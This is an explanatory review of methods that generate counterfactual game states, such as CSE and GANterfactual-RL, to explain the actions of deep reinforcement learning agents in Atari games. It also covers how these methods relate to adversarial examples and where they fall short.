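# Generating counterfactual game states to explain deep reinforcement learning agents

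## What is a counterfactual game state, and why is it hard to make one?

A counterfactual game state is an altered version of a moment in a game, as close as possible to the original, in which a game-playing agent would choose a different action. The agent is a program that has learned to play by trial and error, usually with a neural network that has too many parameters for anyone to work out the reason for an action by inspecting them. To explain an action, researchers therefore show people the original screen next to a similar one on which the agent would have acted differently.

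*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example from the Atari game Pacman. A pill lies in the top right corner of the maze, but the agent goes left instead of taking the fastest path to it. An observer cannot tell whether the agent is avoiding a ghost or has never learned the path. In the counterfactual state, which is the same maze without the ghost, the agent goes right, toward the pill.

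Huber and colleagues take this as an indication that the agent is afraid of the ghost. The pair of pictures counts against the other reading, since an agent that takes the fast path once the ghost has gone has evidently learned something about that path. But "afraid" goes further than the evidence. The agent might avoid anything that moves in that corridor, or avoid ghosts only at that distance, and one pair of pictures cannot separate these possibilities. The pair also doesn't show that the rest of the maze played no part, since moving a pill might have made Pacman turn right as well. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which brought this kind of explanation into machine learning, makes the general point about decisions on people. A counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one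 that leaves race alone doesn't show whether race mattered, because a counterfactual exposes only some of the things a decision depends on.

Counterfactual states are still rarely used in explainable reinforcement learning. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and counted 54 that explain an action by the features of the state behind it, five of which used counterfactual states. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, note that earlier work had kept to Atari games and gridworlds (toy worlds laid out on squares), and they try several methods on a simulated bike-sharing network instead. Producing an image that fits the definition of a counterfactual state is much harder than stating the definition.

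### Agents, states and frames

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in steps. At each step it receives a state s, chooses an action a, and lands in a new state with a reward, which in a game is typically points. The transition function gives the probability of each next state once the state and the action are fixed, so it contains the rules of the game along with whatever chance the game involves. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing. Some policies name one action for each state, π(s) = a, and others give every action a probability, π(a|s). Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less:

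r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

At no point does anyone tell the agent which action was correct.

An Atari agent's state is a stack of several images. The raw screen measures 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) turned the screen grey, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, and gave the agent the last four frames together, an approach that later work largely kept. The agent's input is therefore 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the frames are stacked because a single frame hides velocity. A still from Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is travelling. The stack also makes the state harder to alter, because an object moved in only one of the four frames no longer has a sensible path.

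### The task

Take a query state s, in which the agent chooses a, and a target action a′. The task is to find a counterfactual state s′ that solves

minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′,

where d is some measure of distance between states. The target can also stay open, so that any action other than a will do. Gajcin and colleagues took that course with the bike-sharing agent, whose every action combines a source station, a destination and a number of bikes, which makes for a great many possible targets. Huber and colleagues read the minimal change more strictly: s′ should alter the features that matter to the agent's decision and keep everything else as it was.

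The usual way to attack the problem goes back to Wachter and colleagues, who had loans and exam scores in mind. One of their examples is an applicant whom the bank turned down on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. For a model f, an input x and a desired output y′, they look for the x′ that solves

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term, the prediction term, shrinks as the model's output approaches the desired one. The second, the distance term, keeps x′ close to the original. The number λ sets the weight of the prediction term relative to the distance term. In practice, one solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. The search uses gradient descent, as neural network training does, but it changes the input and keeps the network's weights fixed. Because a single run can get stuck, Wachter and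 colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. For a game, f is the probability that the policy gives to the target action, and y′ is 1.

This search can produce impossible inputs, as it did in Wachter and colleagues' own tests. One model predicted law students' grades from two scores and from race, which the data set coded as 0 or 1. With the simplest distance measure, the search proposed students whose race was 0.3 or −0.4. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search with race set to 0 and then to 1, and keeping whichever solution was closer. That works for one variable, but a frame has thousands of pixels, and nobody can write down which combinations of grey values depict a ghost.

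The difficulty lies in the distance d. The idea of a nearest alternative comes from the philosopher David Lewis, for whom "if S were the case, Q would be the case" holds when Q is true in the closest possible world where S is true. Freiesleben (2020) explains in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that, for Lewis, a close world keeps the laws of nature but may differ in particular facts. Lewis conceded that similarity remained the weak point of his theory. A sum of pixel differences is a much cruder measure of closeness than Lewis's and doesn't take any laws into account.

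### Why changing the pixels directly fails

A researcher can run the search directly on the pixels of a frame, because the policy network is differentiable and its gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction that makes the target action more likely. The result is usually an adversarial example, an input changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's output. Wachter and colleagues anticipated this and called the adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name".

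Such slight changes are enough because their effects add up across the inputs. If the network's output were a weighted sum of its inputs, shifting each input by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the output would raise it by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 28,224 inputs, that sum can be large even when ε is too small to see. Real networks are not linear, but over short distances they are often close enough to linear for this to work.

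Huang, Papernot and colleagues tried it in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), on agents trained with three different algorithms to play four Atari games. Their attack pushes the agent away from its preferred action rather than towards a chosen target, but the mechanism is the same. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, shifting each pixel by 0.001 often cut the agent's score by half or more. In one Pong example, a change too small for an ordinary 8-bit image to store makes the agent miss the ball. Such an image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so the altered frame becomes identical to the original when saved, and showing a person both frames would not explain the agent's behaviour.

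One remedy is to change only a few pixels, but by a lot. Huang and colleagues also tried this, and in Pong the best perturbation was a fake second ball, lower than the real one. This is much more informative because it shows that the agent's choice depends on where the ball is. But Pong has only one ball, so the image is not a possible game state. Changing only a few pixels also doesn't guarantee a meaningful change. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, significantly degraded every Breakout agent they tested by altering 0.01% of the input, which would be about three numbers in a stack of four 84-by-84 frames. Training agents to withstand such attacks has not removed the problem. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites work in which even state-of-the-art robust agents remained susceptible.

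The same formula can produce both counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes them by their aims. An attacker wants a change that nobody sees, whereas an explanation needs a small number of visible changes. Freiesleben finds two formal differences. An adversarial example must make the model wrong about the true label, and a counterfactual explanation must be as close as possible to the original. Neither requirement applies to the other. The first difference is hard to apply to games because a frame has no true label, and Huang and colleagues had to assume that the agent's preferred action was the right one. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in whether the change corresponds to a concept people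 have. That seems the better account for games. It also allows for a possibility Freiesleben reports from the adversarial literature, that networks rely on predictive patterns people do not use. In that case, an imperceptible change would show something true about the agent but would not help the person who wanted an explanation.

The agent's confidence cannot distinguish good counterfactual states from bad ones. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) warn that the probability of the target action can be high for adversarial examples and for frames that anyone would recognise as fake. They also tried an existing tool, the Contrastive Explanation Method, which looks for features missing from an input that would change the output if they were present. With pixels as the features, and after an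 extensive search over settings, it produced either a frame identical to the query state or one covered in white specks, which they call "snow".

### Autoencoders and GANs

Wachter and colleagues argued early on that a counterfactual should come from a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as its closeness to the original. They doubted that counterfactuals could reliably explain images until researchers could better characterise what real images look like. Neural networks that learn to produce images offer a way to do this, and two kinds are relevant here.

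An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses a frame into a short vector (Olson and colleagues use sixteen numbers), and the decoder rebuilds the frame from that vector. Training penalises the difference between the original and the rebuilt frame. Because the vector is too short to record every pixel, it tends to keep the larger structure of the scene. The space of these vectors is called the latent space. To make a new frame, one moves the vector a little and decodes the result. The decoder has been trained only on game frames, but this doesn't guarantee a realistic image, because an ordinary latent space has "holes" that decode into unrealistic ones. A search for a vector that produces the target action can easily end up in a hole. The usual fix is to add a term to the training loss that pushes the vectors towards a distribution fixed in advance, which leaves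 fewer gaps between them.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other to produce realistic images. A generator makes images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, only the generator is used. This basic training rewards only realism, so a counterfactual method must also require the image to resemble a particular query state and to make the agent choose a particular action.

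### What a game adds

Most of these tools were developed for image classifiers, which come with a labelled training set that can also serve as a sample of realistic inputs. An agent has no such set, so researchers usually let the trained agent play and record each state with the action it chose. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these recordings cover what this agent tends to do, so they probably leave out situations that would arise only if it were pursuing another goal.

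An action is also part of a longer course of play. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with a gridworld in which an agent must pick up a key of any colour and carry it to the matching lock. A good explanation of why the agent now moves right may be that it picked up the blue key some steps ago. A classifier's output for a photograph has no such history. Huber and colleagues add that rewards can arrive long after the actions that earned them, and that the reward function specifies the agent's goals only indirectly, so an optimal strategy may not be one that people would expect. A counterfactual state shows the agent's response to one altered moment, and Olson and colleagues say that they leave aside the long-term effects of a policy.

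The rules of the game also limit which states can follow which. Gajcin and Dusparic took a chess position and asked in what position the move from c4 to c8 would be best. They used FACE, an algorithm from the classifier literature that finds a path from one example to another through dense regions of the data. It returned a board very similar to the original but impossible to reach from it by legal moves. In tabular data such as loan applications, similarity can indicate how easy it is to get from one state to another. This doesn't hold in chess, because pawns never move backward and two boards that differ by a single square may be separated by an irreversible move. In an interview with the site AIhub, *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), Gajcin describes such states as similar in their features "but far away in terms of execution".

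Whether that disqualifies the chess position depends on what the person wanted from it. Gajcin and Dusparic want counterfactuals to give advice, and a player can't act on advice that depends on a board they can't legally reach from the current one. Someone who only wants to know what the agent responds to could still learn from the position, and might even learn from a board that never occurs in chess. But the agent may never have been trained on anything like that board, so what it does there may have little to do with how it normally plays.

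## How does an autoencoder redraw a frame so that the agent acts differently?

The first method for drawing counterfactual states of Atari games, usually called counterfactual state explanations (CSE), learns from recordings of the agent's own play, which gives it some chance of staying near situations the agent has encountered. Olson, Neal and colleagues introduced it in a 2019 workshop paper, *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, and Olson and colleagues published a revised version in a journal in 2021. The method was intended for acceptance testing, in which someone watches a replay of the agent, stops at a key frame and asks what would have had to change for the agent to act differently.

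Olson and colleagues chose to redraw the whole frame because they thought existing computer vision methods, which replace a region of an image, would easily break the rules of an Atari game. CSE describes a frame by the agent's action probabilities and a short code for everything else in the scene. A network learns to draw the frame from both. To get a counterfactual state, one changes the action probabilities, keeps the code, and has the network redraw the frame.

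The idea comes from *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017), which edits portraits using an encoder and a decoder. The decoder rebuilds a face from a code and a label such as "glasses" or "no glasses". Changing the label to "glasses" makes the decoder draw the same person with glasses on. CSE replaces the label with the agent's action probabilities. These are harder to draw because a high probability of moving left is not itself visible, as glasses are, so the network has to learn from the recordings which visible features go with which probabilities.

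### A code for the scene and a list of action probabilities

CSE works on a trained agent without changing its weights. Olson and colleagues split the policy network just before its action layer. The first and larger part, A, turns the frame stack s into a vector z = A(s), which had 256 numbers in the 2019 agents. The action layer normally computes a weighted sum of z for each action, then applies a softmax, a function that turns the sums into probabilities. They use π for this layer alone, so π(z) is the list of action probabilities, π(z, a) is the probability of action a, and the whole agent is π(A(s)). Everything in s that affects the agent's choice passes through z, so z can be searched instead of the pixels, which form a far larger space.

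The split leaves out the value function, the agent's estimate of the reward still to come, although Olson and colleagues hoped to apply similar ideas to it. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) later used counterfactual states to examine the value function of an agent playing Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They edited the states directly instead of using a network to draw them. In 96% of cases, the estimate was higher when a diamond was in view and the agent had the iron pickaxe needed to mine it than when either one was missing.

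Two more networks handle the picture. The encoder E turns the frame into its sixteen-number code, E(s), and the generator G draws a frame from E(s) and π(z). In the 2019 version, E has six convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and two fully connected ones, and G roughly reverses this. The action probabilities enter G at its first layer and again at every later one. E and G train together on a reconstruction loss:

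L_AE = average over recorded states of ‖G(E(s), π(A(s))) − s‖²

This is the ordinary autoencoder loss, and it prevents G from drawing a scene that has nothing to do with the query state.

### Making the generator use the action probabilities

If E and G trained on this loss alone, G would ignore the action probabilities, and changing them later would not change the picture. The encoder receives the frame, which largely determines what the agent does, so E(s) can carry all that G needs. Lample and colleagues describe the same behaviour with faces, where an unconstrained decoder learns to ignore the label. Olson and colleagues did not rely on E(s) being so short, at sixteen numbers, that any extra information would help G.

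The autoencoder can't be trained on pairs of frames that show the same scene with two different actions, because the recordings contain no such pairs. Photo collections similarly rarely have the same portrait with and without glasses, so Lample and colleagues remove the label's information from the code. Olson and colleagues do the same with the action. If E(s) contains no information about what the agent was about to do, G can redraw the frame accurately only by using the probabilities.

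This takes another network, the discriminator D, which receives E(s) and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from it:

L_D = average of ‖D(E(s)) − π(A(s))‖²

Unlike a GAN's discriminator, this one never takes an image as input and does not classify frames as real or fake. Its own loss keeps it accurate, which matters because an encoder could easily make a poor discriminator fail while leaving plenty of action information in the code.

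As D learns to predict the action, the encoder learns to make the prediction fail. It does this through a third loss:

L_Adv = −λ × average of H(D(E(s))), where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is entropy, which measures how evenly probabilities are spread. With the six actions of Space Invaders, it ranges from 0, when D assigns all the probability to one action, to log 6, or about 1.79, when D assigns all six the same probability. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls as D's probabilities become more even. Lample and colleagues had trained their encoder to make the discriminator predict the wrong label, which suits labels with two values, and entropy extends the idea to more than two actions.

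If E(s) contained no information about the agent's action, the discriminator D would do best to predict the average of the agent's action probabilities. That average is uneven if the agent favours some actions, as most trained agents do. Training E against D to produce an even spread therefore need not yield a code that is completely free of action information.

The weight λ, which is unrelated to the λ in Wachter and colleagues' formula, sets how strongly the encoder is trained against D. If λ is too low, action information stays in E(s), so G relies little on the probabilities and a new target action changes almost nothing in the frame. If λ is too high, the frame becomes unrealistic. Lample and colleagues found the same trade-off with faces, where a high weight gave blurry portraits and a low one gave weak edits.

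The distortion at high λ probably occurs because the encoder has to discard information that helps to predict the action, even if G needs it to redraw the frame. In Space Invaders, this may include the positions of the cannon, the enemies and the shots. Once they are gone from E(s), G has to recover them from six action probabilities, which are too few to specify where every object is. G can then do little better than draw a typical or blended scene for those probabilities.

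Olson and colleagues used λ = 20 in 2019. In the 2021 version, they used 50, and 100 for an agent they had deliberately made unable to see its own cannon. They found these values by trial and error, so anyone explaining a new agent should expect to search for another. Lample and colleagues also had to raise their weight gradually from zero over the first 500,000 training steps, because otherwise the discriminator's influence overwhelmed the encoder even when the weight was low.

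### Finding probabilities the agent could produce

Once G is trained, CSE must choose which action probabilities to give it. It looks for an internal vector z that the agent might plausibly have, and the action layer computes the probabilities from z. Olson and colleagues warn that setting the probability of the target action, such as "shoot", to 1 and the rest to 0 can produce unrealistic images. An agent about to shoot may still give some probability to shooting while moving, so a list with a single 1 may be unlike anything in G's training data.

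Searching among the vectors z directly runs into the holes described above. To avoid them, Olson and colleagues train a second autoencoder, which works on z and never handles an image. Its encoder E_W maps z to a point z_w, which has 128 numbers in the 2019 version, and its decoder D_W maps the point back. The type is a Wasserstein autoencoder, and its loss has two terms:

L_WAE = average of ‖D_W(E_W(z)) − z‖² + MMD

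The squared difference keeps the decoded vector close to the original. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much the distributions of two sets of points differ. Here it compares the encoded points with points from a fixed distribution, which is the usual way to prevent holes in the encoded space. Olson and colleagues also chose this type of autoencoder because points that are close before encoding tend to stay close afterwards, and they need distances between encoded points to be meaningful.

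The search itself is a version of the task defined at the start. Find the point z_w nearest to E_W(A(s)), the encoded query state, at which the target action a′ is the agent's most probable action. This is hard to solve as a strict condition, so they replace it with a sum for gradient descent to minimise:

‖z_w − E_W(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_W(z_w), a′))

The squared distance keeps the point near the query state. The logarithm lowers the sum as the target action becomes more probable, falling from about −0.1 at a probability of 0.1 to −0.7 at 0.5 and −4.6 at 0.99. Wachter and colleagues' formula includes a weight that can be raised until the output is right, but this sum does not. The descent can therefore stop at a point where the target action is more probable than before but the agent would still choose another.

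Making one counterfactual frame then goes as follows:

1. Run the query state through A and E_W to get the starting point.
2. Move the point by gradient descent until the sum stops falling. Call the result z_w*.
3. Decode it with D_W and apply the action layer, which gives new action probabilities π(D_W(z_w*)).
4. Give G these probabilities together with E(s), the unchanged code of the query state. The frame it draws is the counterfactual state s′.

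Distance here is measured in a compressed version of the agent's own representation. This addresses the problem with pixel differences, because two frames count as close when the agent represents them similarly, though a person may still find them quite different. Some information is lost between steps 3 and 4. The search adjusts a point with 128 coordinates, but only the action probabilities computed from that point reach G. Any two points that lead to the same probabilities therefore produce the same frame, even if they represent very different situations.

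A user can choose the target action a′, since it appears in the formula. However, two later papers, *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) and *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024), state that the user of CSE cannot specify the alternative action. Yet *SAFE-RL* also scores CSE by how often its frames produce the target action, which presupposes that there is one. The misunderstanding may come from the 2019 user study, where Olson and colleagues used a fixed rule to choose the target. They took the action, excluding "do nothing", that required the largest move in the Wasserstein space. This is an odd choice for a method that looks for minimal changes, though it probably made the differences easier for participants to see.

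### Training, and the vanishing bullets

In the 2021 version, the agent plays for 25 million steps to produce the training data, down from 40 million in 2019. At each step, it takes a random action with probability ε = 0.2, which broadens the data by leading the agent into situations that its own policy would seldom reach. The label on each recorded state is the agent's own probability for each action, even when the action taken was random, so G does not learn that the agent acts at random. Successive frames still resemble each other, and Huber and colleagues later objected that such recordings contain many near-duplicates and too few examples of rare actions.

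An obvious fault of the 2019 version was that small objects disappeared, including the shots in Space Invaders. Olson and colleagues recognised that this would matter more in a game like Pong, where the ball is the smallest object on the screen.

The reconstruction loss explains why G can leave out something as small as a shot. Suppose a white shot covers four pixels of a black background, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. If G leaves out the shot, each of those pixels is wrong by 1, and the squared errors add up to 4. If G draws the shot but gets every one of the 33,600 pixels in a raw Atari frame wrong by 0.01, which nobody could see, the squared errors add up to about 3.4. Training can therefore reduce the loss almost as much by correcting these invisible errors as by drawing the shot.

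Olson and colleagues dealt with this in 2021 by clipping the loss so that errors below a constant C = 0.0001 no longer count. Since 0.0001 is 0.01 squared, the invisible flaw in the example would be ignored. Once the background is good enough, improving it further doesn't lower the loss, so training focuses on the parts of the frame that are still visibly wrong. Clipping helped, but small objects still sometimes vanish. A missing object is worse for an explanation than a blurry one, because a person who sees a shot in the query state and none in the counterfactual state will naturally conclude that the shot influenced the agent, when G may have just failed to draw it.

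The 2021 generator also draws only the current frame, while the agent receives a stack of four. G therefore doesn't have to produce consistent motion across several images, but a CSE frame can't be fed back to the agent without three other frames. Huber and colleagues had the same problem with their own method and repeated the new frame four times, which gives the agent a scene where nothing moves.

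To find out whether all these networks are necessary, Olson and colleagues ran ten ablations for the 2021 paper, each a version of the method with a part removed or altered. The 2019 paper had reported only one. For that ablation, they removed the encoder, the discriminator and the Wasserstein autoencoder, trained G to draw the frame from z alone, and moved z by gradient descent to raise the probability of the target action. The resulting frames were not fully realistic, and people rated them far below those of the complete method. This is good evidence against simply following the gradient through the agent's internal vector, but it doesn't show how much each of the three missing parts contributes, because they were all removed at once.

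### What the redrawn frames show

The clearest of the 2019 examples is from Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of squares, colouring each one it lands on and avoiding enemies. In the counterfactual state, the square up and to the right is yellow, the colour of a square already visited, and the agent goes up and to the left instead. A human player would think of this difference too, and it suggests that the agent's choice depends on which squares still need colouring. In another Q\*bert pair, the agent would jump down and to the left if the character stood higher on the pyramid. A viewer learns less from this pair, because moving the character changes nearly everything about the situation at once.

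In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. For the agent to turn the submarine around while firing, a new enemy has to be added on the left of the frame. Olson and colleagues take this to mean that the agent understands where enemies appear and which way the submarine faces. A more cautious reading is that enemies on the left and turning to fire tended to occur together in the recordings, so G learned to draw an enemy there when given that action. The agent may well use the enemy's position, but one pair of frames is weak evidence of understanding.

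In one pair from Crazy Climber, a game about scaling a building, the query state has an enemy overhead. The counterfactual state has no enemy and the agent climbs, much like the Pacman example. In a second pair, only the climber's pose changes, from one suited to moving sideways to one suited to moving up. This counterfactual state mostly shows how the game's controls work, since any sensible player would wait for the right pose before climbing.

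In Space Invaders, the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen, shelters under three barriers and fires at descending enemies. In one pair of original and redrawn frames, the agent's action changes from "move right" to "shoot". From a set of such pairs, Olson and colleagues conclude that the agent has learned to prefer certain places from which it can line up shots safely. The method is well suited to finding such patterns because G has learned what the screen tends to look like when the agent is likely to shoot. Its drawings therefore reflect a habit across many recorded frames as well as the single decision in question. But if the cannon usually stands in a certain place when the agent shoots, G may draw it there whether or not the place itself makes the agent shoot. Testing that would require moving only the cannon and running the agent again.

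The Space Invaders pairs were part of the 2019 user study. Olson and colleagues selected these frames from a replay using a rule based on the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, and skipped the two time steps after each chosen frame to avoid near-duplicates. The examples from the other games may have been picked by hand, and one of the Seaquest frames contains two submarines.

Participants saw the query state, the counterfactual state and a third image highlighting the changes. The highlights help because many changes are small and easy to miss when comparing two busy screens. But G redraws the entire frame, so subtracting the query state from the new frame also picks up blurred edges and lost shots that have nothing to do with the target action. It would be fairer to compare the new frame with G's own reconstruction of the query state, made with the original probabilities, because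 errors common to both images would cancel out. Even then, the highlights wouldn't show which differences change the agent's choice and which merely accompany that change.

### No loss checks the finished frame

No loss in CSE involves running the agent on the frame that G finally draws. The search makes the target action more probable at the decoded vector D_W(z_w*), but the person sees a frame, which the agent might turn into a quite different vector. Huber and colleagues identify this as the method's main structural weakness and note that Olson and colleagues had acknowledged it. G learns only indirectly to draw frames that produce the requested action, by redrawing real frames using the agent's actual action probabilities for them.

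To generate an explanation, G must also combine inputs in a way that did not occur in training. The code and the probabilities always came from the same state in training, but now only the code comes from the query state. If training against the discriminator has removed all action information from E(s), the two should still be compatible. If some remains, the code and the probabilities conflict, and G may draw a compromise between them on which the agent acts as it did before.

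Measured results disagree about how much this matters. When Huber and colleagues retrained CSE with its published code, only 17 to 28% of its frames made the agent choose the target action. Samadi and colleagues got 71 to 100% with other agents, excluding a driving simulator with larger images, where training never converged. In Space Invaders and Ms Pacman, however, they found that CSE had overfitted and drew repeated scenes, as one would expect if the generator had stopped using E(s) and drew a stock picture for each action. Such a picture may well make the agent choose the target action, but it contains little information about the query state.

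An apparent remedy is to run the agent on the finished frame during training and penalise G when the target action is improbable. SAFE-RL does this with the loss −log π(a′|s′), where π is again the whole agent and s′ is a full stack of frames. This removes the mismatch between the search and the picture, but it also directly rewards G for exploiting the agent's weaknesses, as an adversarial attack does. A faint pattern that fools the agent would lower the new loss as much as a visible enemy would, so the other losses have to penalise such patterns.

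## How do GANs translate a frame from one action to another?

CSE trains its generator to reconstruct recorded frames and introduces a new action only when generating an explanation. Huber and colleagues wanted a simpler method that includes the target action in the generator's training. Their method, GANterfactual-RL, borrows from image-to-image translation, in which a network turns a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the background. It treats the frames on which a Pacman agent goes left as one class of images and the frames on which it goes right as another. To explain why the agent went left, a GAN translates the frame into the class "right".

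### Actions as domains

Each action aᵢ defines a domain, the set of all states in which the agent chooses that action:

Aᵢ = {s | π(s) = aᵢ}

Every state belongs to exactly one domain. Translating the query state s into the domain of the target action a′ produces a counterfactual state, as long as the translation preserves the parts of s that don't affect the agent's choice of action.

The comparison with horses and zebras is imperfect, because zebras all have stripes, while the frames on which Pacman goes left may have nothing visible in common. One may have a pill on the left, and another a ghost on the right. Huber and colleagues therefore describe the action as a top-level feature that stands for a combination of underlying features, which the network has to learn from examples. Some borders between domains are also arbitrary. Ms Pacman ignores an action that would run into a wall, so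 in a corridor "up" and "do nothing" can have the same effect. Translating a frame from one to the other would change the agent's output but not what happens in the game. Huber and colleagues avoided such cases in their user study by choosing only target actions that made Pacman turn around in a corridor or take a new direction at an intersection.

Huber and colleagues use StarGAN, which has a single generator G(s, a′) that takes a frame and a target action and handles every pair of actions. Training a separate network to translate from each action to each other action would require 20 networks for the five Pacman actions and 30 for the six in Space Invaders. They kept nearly all of StarGAN's original settings, which its designers had tuned on portraits. One change was to stop flipping training images left to right, a common way to add variety. Flipping is harmless for faces, but a flipped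 Atari frame is often impossible in the game or requires a different action.

### Three losses

StarGAN's discriminator has two outputs. D_src scores how real a frame looks, and D_cls gives a probability for each action that the agent might take on it. The adversarial loss concerns realism:

L_adv = average of D_src(s) − average of D_src(G(s, a′)) − λ_gp × average of (‖∇D_src(ŝ)‖ − 1)²

The discriminator learns to make L_adv large by scoring real frames high and generated ones low. The generator learns to make L_adv small, which it can do only by generating frames that score higher. The last term, the gradient penalty, keeps the length of the gradient close to 1 at points ŝ between real and generated frames. Without it, the discriminator could endlessly widen the gap between the scores of real and generated frames by scaling up all its scores.

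The classification loss concerns the action. It has one version for real frames and one for generated frames:

L_real = average of −log D_cls(a | s)
L_gen = average of −log D_cls(a′ | G(s, a′))

The loss L_real trains the discriminator's action classifier, D_cls, to predict the agent's recorded action a. The loss L_gen trains the generator to produce frames that D_cls assigns to the target action. L_gen is about 2.3 when D_cls gives the target action a probability of 0.1, and about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9.

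The reconstruction loss is meant to preserve the rest of the frame. The generator translates s to the target action and then back to the original one, and the loss compares the result with s pixel by pixel:

L_rec = average of ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁

The discriminator minimises −L_adv + λ_cls L_real, and the generator minimises L_adv + λ_cls L_gen + λ_rec L_rec. The weights are λ_cls = 1, λ_rec = 10 and λ_gp = 10.

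The reconstruction loss, L_rec, only requires that the generator can undo its changes, and a large change can be as easy to undo as a small one. No term compares s with s′ directly. Huber and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the reconstruction loss makes the generator change only what matters to the agent's choice.

L_rec also discourages deletions, which are often the most informative changes. Suppose the generator removes a ghost so that Pacman will go right. To translate the frame back, it has to put the ghost where it was, but the edited frame no longer shows where that was. The generator can still delete the ghost completely, because a ghost covers few pixels and the resulting error is small. It could also leave a trace of the ghost that is too faint for people to see but strong enough for the network to use.

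### A classifier that imitates the agent

The method needs the agent only to produce a list of states and actions. The generator then learns from D_cls, which has learned to imitate the agent, and the agent never receives a generated frame during training. Gajcin and Dusparic accordingly class GANterfactual-RL as model-agnostic and CSE as model-specific. Huber and colleagues applied GANterfactual-RL to agents trained with three algorithms, one based on deep Q-learning and two of the actor-critic type, without using the agents' internal layers. Recordings of a hand-written program or a human player would presumably also work.

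This independence limits validity. Between 46 and 70% of the generated frames made the agent choose the target action, depending on the agent. One likely reason is that D_cls receives a single colour frame, while the agent receives a stack of four grey ones. A single frame doesn't show motion, so the same frame could belong to "up" or "down" in Pong, and no classifier could tell which. Samadi and colleagues also object that filling the stack with four copies of one frame may mislead the agent.

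Another likely reason is that D_cls learns only from real frames, while the generator learns to produce frames for which D_cls predicts the target action. The generator may find adversarial examples, with patterns that lead D_cls to predict the target action but don't lead the agent to choose it. Measuring how often D_cls agrees with the agent on recorded frames and on generated ones would show how much each cause contributes.

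An advantage of leaving the agent out is that the generator can't directly exploit the agent's weaknesses, though adversarial patterns sometimes transfer between networks. Anyone who can run the agent can also test the generated frames and discard those that fail, but this would leave some query states without an explanation.

The imitation does pick up real differences between agents. Huber and colleagues used two Space Invaders agents from Olson and colleagues, a normal one and a flawed one that can't see its own cannon. They chose target actions as different as possible from the original ones. In the examples they show, the generated frames for the flawed agent leave the cannon where it was, whereas those for the normal agent sometimes alter it. CSE also passes this test. D_cls is given frames in which the cannon is visible, so it had apparently learned that the cannon doesn't help predict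 the flawed agent's actions.

A pair of Ms Pacman frames that Saulières reproduces is less helpful. The agent moves right and the target action is left. In the CSE frame Ms Pacman has disappeared, and in the GANterfactual-RL frame she is partly visible in the left part of the maze. Saulières reasonably finds the second frame more convincing. But Ms Pacman is in a different place in that frame, so a viewer learns little about why the agent went right from her original position.

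Gajcin and colleagues wrote a version of the method for states that are lists of numbers and tested it on their bike-sharing agent. Training took about 16 hours, and generating each state then took less than a millisecond. The new states differed from the originals in about 69% of their 38 features, which is a lot for a method meant to make small changes. In 18% of cases they broke a simple constraint, such as a station holding more bikes than its capacity. Gajcin and colleagues attribute this to the generator not accounting for causal relations between features, and they recommend filtering the results.

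The bike-sharing task also shows that treating each action as a domain can leave few examples per domain when there are many actions. With five possible sources, five destinations and up to ten bikes, the agent has 250 possible actions. If each were a domain, the 500,000 recorded states would provide 2,000 examples per action, assuming the agent used them all equally.

### Preparing the recordings

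GANterfactual-RL depends on its recordings more than CSE does, because they are its only source of information about the agent. To avoid near-duplicates and a shortage of rare actions, Huber and colleagues prepare them as follows:

1. The agent plays, taking a random action 20% of the time, as for CSE.
2. They save a state only if the agent's own choice was carried out there, and label it with that action.
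3. They remove duplicates.
4. They discard states from the common actions until every action has the same number.
5. They set some states aside for testing.

Duplicates are common because a trained agent tends to repeat a few good routes, and without step 3 those routes would dominate training. Duplicates can also end up in both the training and test sets, which makes the test too easy. Without balancing, D_cls would do well by predicting the most common action whenever it was uncertain, and the generator might have too few real examples of a rare action to learn what its frames look like. Step 2 is less clearly necessary, because states reached by random actions are still useful. Even a state where a random action replaced the agent's choice could be kept and labeled with the action the agent would have taken, much as Olson and colleagues did.

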